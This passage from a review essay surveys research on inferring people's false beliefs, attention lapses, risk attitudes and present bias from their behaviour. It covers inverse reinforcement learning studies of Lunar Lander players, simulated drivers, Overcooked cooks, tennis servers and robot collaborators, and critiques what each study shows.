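Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, applied this design to people who steer a machine and misjudge how it responds. Recordings of what followed each action show how the machine works, but they don't show what the person expected. The researchers therefore had to infer the person's internal dynamics model from the choice of actions. They write its link to those choices as

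Q(s,a) = Σ T̂(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a)

where T̂(s′|s,a) is the probability the person assigns to reaching s′, R is the known reward, and the person's choices follow the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. The first sum runs over next states and the second over actions.

The method adjusts Q and T̂ together to make the observed actions as probable as possible, with a penalty whenever the two sides of the first equation differ. Because of this penalty, the method can give a strange action a high value only by changing its estimate of where the person thinks that action leads. Otherwise, it could choose any Q that fitted the actions and would learn nothing about beliefs.

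One task isn't enough. If the person only ever heads for one target, the method can explain each action by supposing that the person expected it to lead straight there. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several targets, each with its own Q, and require one T̂ to explain the behaviour in all of them. They also tried a second restriction, which says that whatever the person thinks a button does, some button really does it:

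T̂(s′|s,a) = Σ T(s′|s,b) f(b|s,a)

Here T is the true dynamics, and f(b|s,a) is the probability that someone who presses a in state s expects the effect of b. In this model, a person may think that "left" moves them down, but not that it carries them across the map.

The first test of the method used a 7×7 grid, with each of the 49 squares as a target and up to 1,000 demonstrations per target. One simulated user mixed up the four direction buttons in the same way everywhere. Another user's confusion depended on the square, so that "left" might mean down in the top half of the grid and right in the bottom half. Estimates of both users' beliefs became more accurate as the number of targets increased, but the uniform confusion was much easier to learn. The restriction on button effects improved the estimates for the uniform confusion and had mixed results for the other.

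In a second simulation, the arrow keys accelerated a point that then kept drifting, but the user believed the point moved only when they pressed a key. This user overshot the target, swung back and forth around it or left the area. The method correctly inferred that the user didn't believe in inertia. Reddy and colleagues chose this error because psychologists have found that people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia.

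They then tried the whole design on the grid. They estimated how a simulated user had mixed up the buttons and gave that estimate to a standard IRL algorithm, which recovered accurate rewards from the user's misguided routes. The same algorithm failed when they assumed the user knew what the buttons did.

They asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a simple video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. There were nine tasks, each with the flags in a different place. The researchers drew 100 random combinations of seven physics settings and looked for a mixture of them under which the participants' play would have been closest to optimal. Game speed mattered far more than the other six settings, and the best-fitting speed was slower than the real one. The participants played as though they underestimated gravity, and often crashed.

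Reddy and colleagues used this estimate to help the players. When a player pressed a key, the program calculated where the spacecraft would have gone in the slower game, then took the action in the real game that would bring the spacecraft closest to that position. Each participant played 45 rounds with this help and 45 without. With help, they landed successfully more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both). On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their *intended* actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Their agreement that it carried out their actions, with no mention of intention, rose only from 4.83 to 5.50. We would expect this pattern if the players had known which keys they were pressing but misjudged the effects.

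The improvement is weaker evidence about the players' beliefs than it looks. The help also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, and players went from 18 actions a minute to 84. A slower spacecraft is probably easier to fly whatever the player believes about gravity. A player who knew exactly how fast it fell but couldn't react in time might have crashed in much the same way and benefited from the same help. Reddy and colleagues raise the related possibility that a person knows the real physics but plans with a simpler version because the real one is too hard to plan with. They had no independent record of what their participants believed, but they could have obtained one by asking participants to predict where the spacecraft would be in two seconds, as Buehler and colleagues did by asking students about submission dates.

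The study also doesn't show that the method can distinguish one person's beliefs from another's. The program that helped each player had learned from earlier players, and the researchers report that each player's own data led to the same model. The players may have shared one misjudgement, or the method may have been too coarse to detect differences between them. The researchers also inferred rewards from a simulated user's mistakes, but didn't try to infer them from the participants' mistakes.

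### Estimating beliefs and rewards together

It would be more convenient to estimate beliefs and rewards from the same behaviour, without any tasks where the reward is known. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (Herman, Gindele and colleagues, 2016) formulates the problem in a way that allows this. The method has separate sets of parameters for the reward, what the agent believes its actions do, and what they actually do. The agent's choices depend on the first two sets, and the observed results depend on the third.

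In their experiments, however, they assumed that the agent knew the truth, so the second and third sets were identical. A simulated agent crossed a satellite map on which moves succeeded 80% of the time in the open but only 30% of the time in forest. It had to weigh short cuts through the trees against longer, safer routes. Estimating the reward and the terrain together gave more accurate results than estimating the terrain first by counting successes and failures, especially when there were few demonstrations. An agent that keeps out of the forest leaves few forest moves to count, but its detours are also evidence that the forest is hard to cross.

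This inference depends on the agent being right about the forest. If the agent avoided easy forest because of a groundless fear, an observer using the same method would take the detours as evidence that the forest was difficult. The experiments of Herman and colleagues therefore show that an observer can learn about the world from a well-informed agent's choices, but not that an observer can detect a false belief.

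Reddy and colleagues tested the harder problem of inferring beliefs and rewards together. They adapted the 2016 method so that beliefs could differ from reality, and applied it to the simulated user with mixed-up buttons. The rewards it inferred were better than random but much worse than those obtained by first measuring the user's beliefs on tasks with known rewards. Reddy and colleagues connect this result to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, and add that their own algorithm can in principle run without known rewards but usually fails to find the right beliefs that way. The comparison covers one simulated task in which the user's beliefs were severely wrong, so joint estimation might still work when people's beliefs are closer to the truth.

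### Drivers who miss the ice

A driver who knows perfectly well what ice does may still skid on a patch they didn't notice. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, by Sounak Banerjee and colleagues, treats oversights of this kind as the bias to estimate. It models a driver in three steps:

1. The driver picks a subset C of the objects on the road to pay attention to.
2. The driver plans the best route as if those were the only objects there.
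3. The driver follows that plan on the real road, with all the objects present.

The probability of picking a subset is

P(C) ∝ exp(V(C) − |C| + Σ λᵢnᵢ(C))

V(C) is the reward that the resulting plan would actually earn, and |C| is the number of objects in the subset, which represents the effort of attending to them. The last term represents habit, where nᵢ(C) is the number of objects of type i in the subset and the weight λᵢ sets how strongly that type draws the driver's attention. A negative λ for ice describes someone who tends to overlook it. The formula favours useful subsets, as if the driver already had some idea of how much reward each oversight would lose.

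Banerjee and colleagues tried to recover these weights in a simple grid game. Reaching the goal earned 100 points, hitting a traffic cone lost 10, and hitting a parked car lost 100 and ended the drive. Ice carried no penalty but made the car slip sideways 40% of the time. They created 1,000 simulated drivers with random weights between −50 and 50 for ice, cones and parked cars, and recorded 125 drives by each. The estimated weights for ice and cones were close to the true ones over a wide range, but the estimates for parked cars were poor.

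We can see why from the formula. Suppose a driver who ignores a parked car hits it instead of reaching the goal, a difference of about 200 points. The log odds that the driver attends to the car are then roughly 200 − 1 + λ, which is at least 149 for any weight λ in the range, so all 1,000 drivers would notice it. If a parked car is nowhere near the route, λ affects whether the driver notices it, but noticing it doesn't change the drive. With a cone in the way, the log odds are about 10 − 1 + λ, so drivers with a weight well below −9 hit it and the others go round. Behaviour in this model is therefore least informative about attention to the most dangerous objects. Real drivers do sometimes hit parked cars, so the model could easily be wrong about them.

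Next, Banerjee and colleagues tested whether an observer could explain the oversights as preferences, without modeling attention. They generated 100 drives by someone who tended to overlook ice. Then they fitted an IRL model that was given the true reward but could add a bonus for driving on ice and another for driving on ice between cones. It could also adjust the discount rate and two kinds of random error. Even the best fit was poor. The original driver crossed two patches of ice between the cones about equally often, whereas the fitted driver crossed the first, largely avoided the second and sometimes never reached the goal.

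A reward with a separate number for every action on every square, such as the log-policy reward that Rawat and Rust describe, could have matched how often the driver crossed each patch. The failure was shown only for a model with two bonuses, in one scenario that the researchers picked to demonstrate it. But most IRL applications restrict the reward in a similar way, so the warning is relevant in practice.

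The last experiment used ten scenes from traffic recordings published by Waymo, a self-driving car company. Banerjee and colleagues chose scenes in which one car had to yield, merge or change lanes, and put a simulated driver in control of it while the other cars followed their recorded paths. To keep the calculation manageable, this driver could attend to only one other vehicle at a time. Three weights determined which one, based on each vehicle's position, direction of travel and whether it was on a collision course. The researchers reliably recovered the weights of 215 simulated drivers from 80 drives each, or about 12 minutes of driving.

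The researchers measured the attention of simulated drivers in real recorded traffic. The recordings show where cars went but not which controls people used, so a pretrained driving program supplied the behaviour. The observer was given the reward, the same driving program and the three possible influences on attention, and only had to estimate three numbers. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that they took the reward as given, and leave tests on human behaviour and joint inference of rewards and attention to future work.

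Rane, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, had already set up the joint problem on a small scale. In their grid worlds, a person can reach some goals only by using notches, which they may not understand or pay attention to. An observer who doesn't consider this may conclude that the person prefers the goal they walked to, even though they preferred the other one but saw no way to reach it. Rane and colleagues compared two observers on twelve routes through three grids. One inferred only the reward, and the other jointly inferred the reward and the person's understanding of the grid.

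Suppose goal A lies behind the notches and goal B doesn't. The second observer initially thinks the person is equally likely to prefer A or B, and equally likely to know about the notches or not. The person then walks to B. This rules out only one of the four combinations, in which the person prefers A and knows about the notches. The person prefers B in two of the remaining three, so the observer now gives B a probability of 2/3. An observer who assumed the person knew about the notches would be certain of B. The joint model avoids this false certainty, though it leaves open which goal the person prefers. To learn more, the observer could watch the person choose on a grid where A is in plain sight.

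### Cooks who repeat their mistakes

The simulated users and drivers all had the kind of bias that the observer was looking for. When the reward is known, an observer can also check whether real people's errors are random without choosing a bias in advance. Laidlaw and Dragan did this with recordings of people playing Overcooked, a cooperative video game in which two players prepare soup. The team's goal is to deliver the soup, so the reward is clear. But a Boltzmann model given this reward predicted the players' next actions no better than random guessing in any of the three kitchens tested.

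They attribute this to people's consistency. Someone who takes the slightly longer of two walking routes to work on Monday will tend to take it on Tuesday too. But when the reward is known, the Boltzmann model treats each day's choice as independent, so seeing the person take the longer route four days in a row doesn't change its prediction for the fifth.

Laidlaw and Dragan therefore apply the Boltzmann formula to whole policies:

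P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

where J(π) is the total reward that policy π earns on average. The person draws a policy once and keeps it. For example, suppose that 90% of people take the short route nine days in ten, and the other 10% take the long route nine days in ten. Before seeing anything, we'd give the long route an 18% chance on any day. After four long walks, the odds that this person belongs to the second group are 729 to 1, and the chance of a fifth long walk is 90%.

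In the game, the researchers used a neural network to represent the many possible policies and updated the prediction after each action. Within a single game of less than three minutes, the new model predicted players' actions nearly as well as an imitation model trained on recordings of other people in the same kitchens. It needed only the reward and a model of the kitchen in advance, not human data.

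This is good evidence that people's errors in a known-reward task can be systematic. But the method can only show that a cook keeps taking the longer way round the counter, not why. The cook might think it's quicker, might not have noticed the other way, or might be following a habit, and each explanation predicts a different response if somebody pointed out the shorter route.

Laidlaw and Dragan argue that if the Boltzmann model can't explain behaviour when the reward is known, no one could use it to infer the correct reward from behaviour alone. That may be too strong, since Shah and colleagues' exact planner recovered nearly all the available reward from an optimal demonstrator despite predicting its actions poorly. The new model might still lead to better reward inference, but Laidlaw and Dragan leave that for later work.

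### What tennis players believe about their serves

In professional tennis, the reward is known, the stakes are real and data are plentiful. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, studied where servers aim, using volunteer-compiled records of professional matches. A serve can go to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body. According to game theory, a server who mixes these directions optimally should have the same chance of winning the service game with each, because otherwise the server could do better by using the best one more often.

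Anderson and colleagues rejected this prediction for most of the elite players they examined. For each pair of players, they estimated how likely a serve in each direction was to go in and how likely the server was to win the point if it did. They let these probabilities depend on the score and on the directions of the previous two first serves. Then they calculated the best serve in every situation. Rafael Nadal won 71% of his service games against Novak Djokovic and would have won 91.5% with the calculated strategy. Djokovic won 83% of his service games against Nadal and would have won 93.7%.

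The scoring system can turn small errors on each serve into gaps of this size. A server who wins 50% of points wins half of their service games, but one who wins 55% of points wins 62.3% of service games. The calculation also assumes that the receiver doesn't react. Anderson and colleagues don't recommend the strategy to players, because a server following it would always make the same choice in the same situation, and an opponent would eventually learn to expect it.

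To find out why players serve as they do, Anderson and colleagues took winning as the reward, inferred the players' beliefs from their serves and compared those beliefs with how the serves had turned out. They did this under three assumptions about how far ahead servers plan, which were to the end of the service game, to the end of the point or only for the current serve. Planning to the end of the point fitted best in most cases. Given the estimated beliefs, planning further ahead would have gained such a server almost nothing. Anderson and colleagues conclude that players choose well given their beliefs, but that many of their beliefs about their own and their opponents' strengths are wrong.

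The estimates depend on how far ahead the researchers assume the server looks. If they assumed that servers planned for the whole game, the same serves implied beliefs far more pessimistic than the actual results justified. Someone who assumed the wrong planning horizon would therefore have estimated the wrong beliefs, even with the right reward.

Other researchers doubt that there is a mistake to explain. Anderson and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gauriot, Page and Wooders, who analysed nearly 500,000 serves and found win rates consistent with theory, more so among better players. Anderson and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the fact that they treat a service game as a connected sequence, in which one serve affects the next, while earlier studies treated each point as a separate contest.

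### Whether the reward is really known

Players may also care about how they win. *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition* (2026) estimates how much professional tennis players value the way they play as well as the result. It reports that a large majority care to some degree about how they play, and that most give up some chance of success for it, which noticeably affects match results and expected earnings.

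Suppose a tennis player keeps serving to the left, which wins 60% of points, when serving at the body wins 65%. If we assume that the player cares only about winning, the player must overrate the serve to the left. If we instead assume that the player knows the percentages, the player must enjoy that serve enough to give up five points in a hundred for it. Both explanations fit the serves, but showing the player the percentages might tell us which is right, since only a player with a false belief should then change direction.

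The same problem affects the walker. Suppose the walker dislikes the woods (r = −3) and correctly gives the path an 80% chance. A researcher who fixes r at 0 will wrongly infer that the walker gives it 50%. In spring, when the true reward is −1, correcting for this nonexistent bias gives an estimate of +2, while ordinary IRL, which makes no correction, would have given −1.

Researchers choose games and experiments for their clear objectives, but an objective doesn't fully specify a reward function. For Lunar Lander, Reddy and colleagues used a reward that penalised speed and tilt as well as crashes. The game's designers, not the players, had set the size of each penalty, so a player who enjoyed steep dives would look like one who underestimated gravity. Filan's objection about the value of money applies even to gambles with stated payoffs, which seem safer.

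### Whether a bias carries over to another task

Even a correct estimate of a person's bias helps researchers infer what the person wants only if the bias stays the same in a task with an unknown reward. How likely that is depends on what causes the bias. If lander pilots crash because they misjudge gravity, they should keep misjudging it in any version of the game until experience corrects them. If they crash because they can't react quickly enough, the apparent false belief should disappear when the game is slowed down. Both explanations fit play at the original speed, so we can't use an estimate from that speed alone to predict what will happen at another. Reddy and colleagues assume that a person's beliefs about a machine stay fixed, and consider this reasonable for someone who has practised and still finds the machine unintuitive.

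Beliefs can also be specific to a situation. The simulated user whose button confusion varied from square to square was harder to learn about, since what the observer learned in one square might not apply in the next. Tennis players' beliefs probably vary in this way too. Anderson and colleagues estimated separate chances for each pair of opponents, and a player's error about serving to Djokovic's left may not carry over to serving to another opponent's left, let alone to decisions off the court.

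Attention also changes with experience. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that someone who has driven for years in North Dakota will have learned to look out for ice, while a driver from southern California may tend to ignore it. If the Californian moved north, the weight for ice should rise after a winter or two, and an observer still using the old estimate would mistake the driver's new caution for a new dislike of risk. We also can't use a weight for ice to predict how well the driver notices cyclists.

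None of the studies of people estimated a bias in one set of tasks and then used it to infer an unknown reward in another. Laidlaw and Dragan predicted later actions in the same kitchen during the same game, and Reddy and colleagues helped people land the same spacecraft at the same nine sites. Researchers tested this step only in simulation, using a false belief, and they had mixed up the simulated user's buttons in the same way for both sets of tasks.

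## Inferring attitudes to risk from how people drive and work with robots

A person's attitude to risk affects only choices with uncertain outcomes. In principle, this makes it easier to separate from what the person wants than a false belief or an oversight would be. A researcher can learn what the person wants from choices without uncertainty, then estimate the attitude to risk from the uncertain ones.

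### A closed railway crossing

A commuter can take a detour that always adds 5 minutes to the trip, or a short cut over a railway crossing. The crossing is closed one day in five, and on those days the commuter waits 20 minutes. The short cut adds 4 minutes on average, but the commuter takes the detour.

A risk-neutral person, who judges an uncertain cost by its average, would do this only if the wait felt worse than 25 minutes of driving. Alternatively, the commuter may count the wait as exactly 20 minutes but dislike the risk. To describe this second possibility, we need a risk measure, which is a rule that turns an uncertain cost into a single number that the person can compare with a sure cost. The ordinary average is one risk measure. Another is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages only the worst cases:

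CVaR_α(Z) = the average of the cost Z over the worst share α of cases

If α is 40%, CVaR is the average over the worst 40 days out of every 100. These are the 20 days when the crossing is closed and 20 of the days when it's open, so the average is (20 × 20 + 20 × 0)/40 = 10. That is more than 5, so the commuter takes the detour. When α is 100%, CVaR is the ordinary average, and it approaches the worst case as α shrinks.

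A third possible explanation is that the commuter is risk-neutral and counts the wait as 20, but wrongly believes that the crossing is closed every other day. The short cut then seems to average 10 as well.

Watching the commuter at more crossings may not help. If a crossing is closed on a share p of days, and p is 40% or less, the worst-40% rule values the short cut at 20p/0.4, or 50p. A risk-neutral person who counts the wait as 50 arrives at the same number. These two people would agree about every crossing that is closed on fewer than 40% of days, so a researcher who studied only rare delays could never tell them apart. Other choices do separate the three explanations. The numbers in brackets are what the person thinks the wait, or the risk of it, is worth:

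| Choice | Hates waiting (counts it as 50) | Judges by the worst 40% | Thinks the crossing is closed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-minute detour, or a 20% chance of a wait | Detour (10) | Detour (10) | Detour (10) |
| 25-minute detour, or a certain wait | Detour (50) | Wait (20) | Wait (20) |
| 15-minute detour, or a second crossing that is closed whenever the first is open | Detour (40) | Detour (20) | Second crossing (10) |

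The second choice involves no risk, so it shows how much the commuter dislikes waiting. The third separates caution from a false belief. Someone who thinks the first crossing is closed half the time must think the second is open half the time, whereas a cautious person expects the worst at both crossings.

### Caution as a set of probabilities

CVaR belongs to a family known as coherent risk measures, which satisfy four conditions. An option that never costs more than another can't be riskier. Adding a fixed cost to every outcome adds the same amount to the risk, and doubling every cost doubles it. Finally, two uncertain costs together are never riskier than the sum of their separate risks, which means that diversifying can't do harm. A theorem by Artzner and colleagues from 1999 shows that a risk measure ρ satisfies these conditions exactly when it has the form

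ρ(Z) = max E_q[Z], over all q in P

Here P is a set of probability distributions, and E_q[Z] is the average cost if q is correct. The person acts as though they considered several sets of odds and judged each option by the set that makes it look worst. If P contains only the true probabilities, the person is risk-neutral. If P contains every possible distribution, they prepare for the worst outcome, however unlikely. For the commuter who judges by the worst 40% of cases, P contains every chance of closure from 0 to 50%. The first crossing looks worst at 50%, and the second looks worst at 0, when it would certainly be closed.

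A set of probabilities can also describe someone who doesn't know the odds. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people choose the first urn when offered $10 for drawing a red ball, and also when offered $10 for drawing a black one. No single estimate of the second urn's contents can explain both choices, because the share of red balls would have to be below half in one case and above half in the other. A set of estimates from 30% to 70% red can explain them if people judge the second urn by its worst case, which is a 30% chance of winning for either color.

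A disadvantage of this flexibility is that a researcher who has estimated P can't tell from it whether the person dislikes risk or doesn't know the odds, because the model represents both in the same way.

### Ten drivers behind an erratic car

The first attempt to recover such a set together with a person's costs used a driving game. In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, Majumdar, Singh and colleagues (2017) asked ten participants to follow another car as closely as possible without passing it. Every two seconds the leading car switched at random to one of five speed settings, and in 2.5% of these switches it slowed sharply. Participants knew the five settings but not their probabilities, and a timer showed when the next change was due. Some participants dropped back just before each change and closed in again afterwards, while others stayed close throughout.

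Once the leader has picked a setting, nothing is uncertain until the next change. A driver's reactions are therefore riskless choices, like the choice at a crossing that is certain to be closed. Majumdar and colleagues made use of this as follows:

1. They applied ordinary IRL to the reactions to learn how much the driver minded falling behind, getting too close and moving the joystick abruptly.
2. They started with a set P containing every possible distribution over the five settings.
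3. They looked at what the driver did just before each change, and deleted from P any distribution under which that behaviour would have looked too costly to choose.

The commuter illustrates the third step. If the wait counts as 20 minutes and the commuter risks the crossing rather than take a 12-minute detour, they can't be allowing for a chance of closure above 60%, so we can delete all higher probabilities.

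Because P starts out as large as possible, a driver will seem extremely cautious until there are enough data to shrink it. This appears to have happened with one participant, whose P still included almost every distribution at the end. For that person, the new model's prediction error was about twice the risk-neutral model's. The new model predicted following distance better for eight of the other nine, by as much as 30%. But if we average the published errors over all ten drivers, the new model's error is only 2% lower, because the one failure cancels nearly all of the gain.

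The most cautious driver fell back even further than the model predicted. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that this person may have overestimated how much the leader would slow down, having rarely seen it happen. The model had no way to represent such a false belief about the manoeuvre.

Singh and colleagues, a partly overlapping team, repeated the study in a more realistic simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, again with ten participants. Every 1.5 seconds the leader accelerated, braked or carried on, with a 30% chance of each, or changed lanes, with a 10% chance. This time the model assumed that drivers planned for two successive manoeuvres. With the earlier method, the researchers would have had to work out what each driver would have done after every manoeuvre the leader didn't make. Instead, they adjusted the costs and the set of probabilities together until a Boltzmann model made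 the observed driving as likely as possible.

For problems with a single decision, they also found a way to estimate the probabilities and cost weights together, without first isolating riskless choices. The equations multiply these unknowns together, which makes them hard to solve, so the method treats each product as one unknown. For example, if the chance of braking is 0.5 and the weight on distance is 0.8, their product is 0.4. Adding the products for distance over all the manoeuvres recovers the weight of 0.8, because the probabilities sum to 1. In a simulation with 200 demonstrations, the estimated weights clustered near the true ones. The estimates are approximate, though, because the method doesn't force the products to be consistent with a single set of weights.

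After one minute of training data in the simulator, the risk-sensitive model predicted following distance better than the risk-neutral model for all ten drivers. Its error in the test minute was between 2.6% and 22.0% lower, or 10.6% lower on average. The error fell most for a driver who kept about six car lengths behind the leader. For this driver, the inferred chance that the leader would brake ranged from about 50% to 85%, although the true figure was 30%.

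### What better prediction proves

These results are good evidence that some of the drivers did not minimise their average cost under the true probabilities. The researchers tested the models on driving data they hadn't used for fitting, so the extra parameters alone can't explain the improvement.

It is less clear that attitudes to risk caused the improvement. The risk-neutral model used the true probabilities, which nobody had told the participants. A risk-neutral participant who watched the leader for a minute and wrongly concluded that it braked half the time would look risk-averse in this comparison. A fairer comparison would have been with a model of a risk-neutral driver who misjudges the probabilities, fitted to the same data.

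One participant's results are particularly hard to interpret as caution. This person often braked early to keep a safe distance, but the inferred set gave a very low probability to the leader braking and a wide range of probabilities to it accelerating. Worry that the leader might accelerate wouldn't normally make a driver brake. Singh and colleagues describe the participant as averse to ambiguity, but the set may reflect a habit or a misunderstanding of the game.

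The choice of model also changed the preferences inferred for this driver. The risk-sensitive model gave a weight of 0.64 to falling behind and 0.07 to getting too close, while the risk-neutral model gave 0.23 and 0.19. Under the risk-neutral model, the early braking looks like a stronger dislike of being close. The risk-sensitive model predicted this driver's following distance 13% better, but there was no independent record of the driver's preferences to check either set of weights against. Better prediction doesn't guarantee more accurate weights, since in the simulations by Shah and colleagues, the method that predicted actions best recovered almost none of the reward.

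Singh and colleagues prove that their single-decision method will predict every action correctly, given known costs and unlimited demonstrations of a suitable kind, but they don't prove that the set it infers is the person's own.

A more demanding test would change the costs. If P describes the driver, and not just their behaviour in this game, it should still predict how they follow a car when the penalty for a collision is ten times larger. Singh and colleagues mention predictions of this kind as a reason for estimating costs and risk attitudes separately, but they used the same game for the training minute and the test minute.

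### Yellow lights and unstable towers

Prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics, can explain why someone who buys insurance also buys lottery tickets, which coherent risk measures can't easily do. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) used a value function based on the theory to learn from sequences of decisions. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) tested the theory on people choosing between risky options, sometimes alongside a robot.

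In their version, a person turns a gain of R into R^a and a loss of the same size into −λR^b. If a and b are below 1, each extra point matters less than the one before, and if λ is above 1, losses matter more than gains. The person also replaces the probability p of a gain with

w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

which, for typical values of c, makes small chances seem larger and large chances seem smaller. Losses have a similar formula with its own exponent. The resulting values take the place of Q in the Boltzmann formula.

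In the main experiment, a person and a robot arm stacked cups into a tower. A stable tower earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood but collapsed 80% of the time, so it averaged 21. If a is 0.88, the sure 20 points feel like 14.0 and the 105 points like 60.1, which makes the gamble worth 12.0, and the person builds the stable tower. If c is also 0.61, the 20% chance feels like 26%, which makes the gamble worth about 15.7, and the person builds the unstable tower. Because the theory can fit either choice, a good fit to the choice people made is weak evidence that the theory is right.

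Ten people built towers with the robot in a laboratory, and they chose the stable tower in 75% of trials, although its average reward was lower. A Boltzmann model can't predict this, because it never gives the option with the lower average reward a probability above one half. A robot that used this model kept reaching for the wrong cup. With the prospect-theory model, the robot got in people's way less, and each person and robot finished sooner.

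The same model also described the answers of 50 people in an online version of the task, and of 30 people asked whether they would speed up or stop at a yellow light. But in these surveys Kwon and colleagues fitted each model to the proportion of people who chose each option, then measured how closely it reproduced those same proportions, a test that a model with several adjustable parameters can hardly fail.

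An appendix reports a better experiment, in which seventeen people played two maze games. The researchers fitted the models to each person's moves in one maze and tested them on the other. Prospect theory predicted the moves in the other maze better (p < 0.05). Twelve people gave up a sure 2 points for a 5% chance of 25, which is worth only 1.25 on average. Fifteen turned down an option with a higher average because it carried a 5% chance of losing 10 points, so at least ten people did both. Someone who judged every option by its worst cases would never have taken the first gamble.

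Kwon and colleagues assumed that they knew the reward and the probabilities, and they learned only the distortions. That assumption is questionable for the yellow light. In the survey, running a red light meant a $500 ticket, while stopping meant a fine for returning a rental car late. Most people stopped even when the light had only a 5% chance of turning red, and the fitted model implied that they overestimated both that chance and the cost of running the light. But some of them may have stopped because they were thinking about collisions or disliked breaking the law, and the reward included neither.

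### Money already earned

All these models ignore what a person has gained so far. Under a coherent risk measure, past earnings add the same fixed amount to every option, so they can't change which one is best. Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, argue that past earnings do affect people's choices. They expect most people offered either a safe €50 or a gamble that pays €150 or nothing to take the €50 if they have earned nothing yet, but to gamble if they already have €1,000.

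In their model, the person maximises the average of U(G), where G is the total reward over the whole task and U is a utility function. If U is a straight line, the person is risk-neutral, and if it flattens out, they are risk-averse. If U is the square root and the two results of the gamble are equally likely, a person starting from nothing values the safe option at √50, or 7.1, and the gamble at half of √150, or 6.1, so they prefer the safe option. A person starting from €1,000 values the safe option at 32.4 and the gamble at 32.8, so they prefer the gamble.

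Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their laboratory what they would do at each point of a five-step game, depending on how much they had earned. Ten gave answers that depended on past earnings. This is modest evidence against the models used in the driving studies, because the participants only described their choices, and being asked the same question for different earnings may have led them to think their answer should change.

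The paper also proves how much a researcher can learn about U when the reward is known. If nothing in the environment is random, U has no effect on behaviour, so riskless choices can be used to learn rewards but not attitudes to risk. In a single random environment, several utility functions usually fit the same behaviour, and some of them predict incompatible choices in other environments. Knowing the person's best choices in every possible environment would identify U uniquely. Lazzati and Metelli say the most interesting version of the problem is learning the reward and the utility together, but they solve the version in which the reward is given.

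### Mistake or preference

Kwon and colleagues call risk-averse choices suboptimal and attribute them to a cognitive bias. Lazzati and Metelli model the same kind of choice as optimal for someone with a curved utility function. Robots using the two models might make identical predictions about a person, and those predictions are enough for staying out of the person's way. The disagreement matters when a machine chooses on the person's behalf, because it must either follow the person's caution or correct it.

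The best argument for correcting it concerns small risks that recur. If the commuter faces the same choice every day, the detour takes 1,825 minutes a year. The short cut would take 1,460 on average and would be quicker in about 99 years out of 100. Even the worst 40% of years would average only about 1,610 minutes. A commuter who applies the worst-40% rule to each day takes the detour, but would take the short cut if they applied the rule to whole years. On seeing the totals, they would probably prefer the short cut.

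Curved utility is a weak defence of such a habit. Singh and colleagues cite the economist Matthew Rabin's theorem that, under expected utility, even slight caution about moderate sums implies implausibly extreme caution about large ones. Few people who insure their phones are that cautious in their other decisions. Where caution comes from misjudging the odds, as it may have for some of the drivers, it is a mistake by any standard.

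Logic doesn't require people to maximise an average. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, the founders of expected utility theory, allowed any utility function, and Artzner and colleagues proposed the conditions for coherent risk measures as requirements of rational risk assessment. Averages are a poor guide when a loss can't be made good later, as when a driver hits the car in front. It can also be sensible to allow for bad odds when you don't know the real ones.

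People can also seem risk-averse when they are choosing what is best on average, but by a measure the researcher didn't use. If the commuter loses an hour's pay for arriving more than ten minutes late, the detour is cheaper on average, and a researcher who measures only travel time would mistake that choice for a bias.

More observations can show that someone's caution is consistent, or extends to choices with different odds, but a consistent mistake looks the same as a consistent preference. The riskless choices in the crossing example can rule out a hatred of waiting, and the second crossing can rule out a simple false belief. That leaves a person who really does judge each day by its worst cases, and their choices don't show whether they would want help to stop doing so. We could tell the commuter how often the crossing is closed, show them the yearly totals and ask whether they still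 preferred the detour. If they did, that would be a good reason to respect the choice, but only because we had already assumed that a person's considered answer counts for more than their habit.

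## Present bias estimated from real-life decisions

Someone who keeps putting off a medical test may find the test very unpleasant, or may give too little weight to their future health. A gentler test would help in the first case, and a deadline might help in the second. Economists have tried to tell such explanations apart using records of real-life decisions.

### The economists' model

Economists usually analyse these records with a dynamic discrete choice model. In each period, a person in state s picks one action from a short list. The action brings an immediate reward r(s,a) plus a momentary shock that the researcher can't see, and affects which state comes next. The person takes the action with the highest sum of reward, shock and discounted future value. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, this is the Boltzmann model with a rationality coefficient of 1.

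According to Rawat and Rust, the two fields differ mainly in how they solve and estimate the model and in how they use the reward function. IRL researchers use it to train machines, while economists use it to predict what people would do under new conditions. Denmark, for example, has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that past records can't show how people would respond to a much lower tax. Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish consumers' preferences under the existing tax in 2022, then used them to simulate other rates.

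To allow for time inconsistency, economists generally replace the hyperbolic formula with a simpler one, known as beta-delta discounting. At time t, the person values a sequence of rewards at

U = r_t + β(δ r_{t+1} + δ² r_{t+2} + δ³ r_{t+3} + …)

Here δ is an ordinary discount factor. The present-bias factor, β, is an extra discount that applies equally to everything that isn't immediate. (It is unrelated to the rationality coefficient, which usually has the same letter.) With β = 1, the person discounts exponentially.

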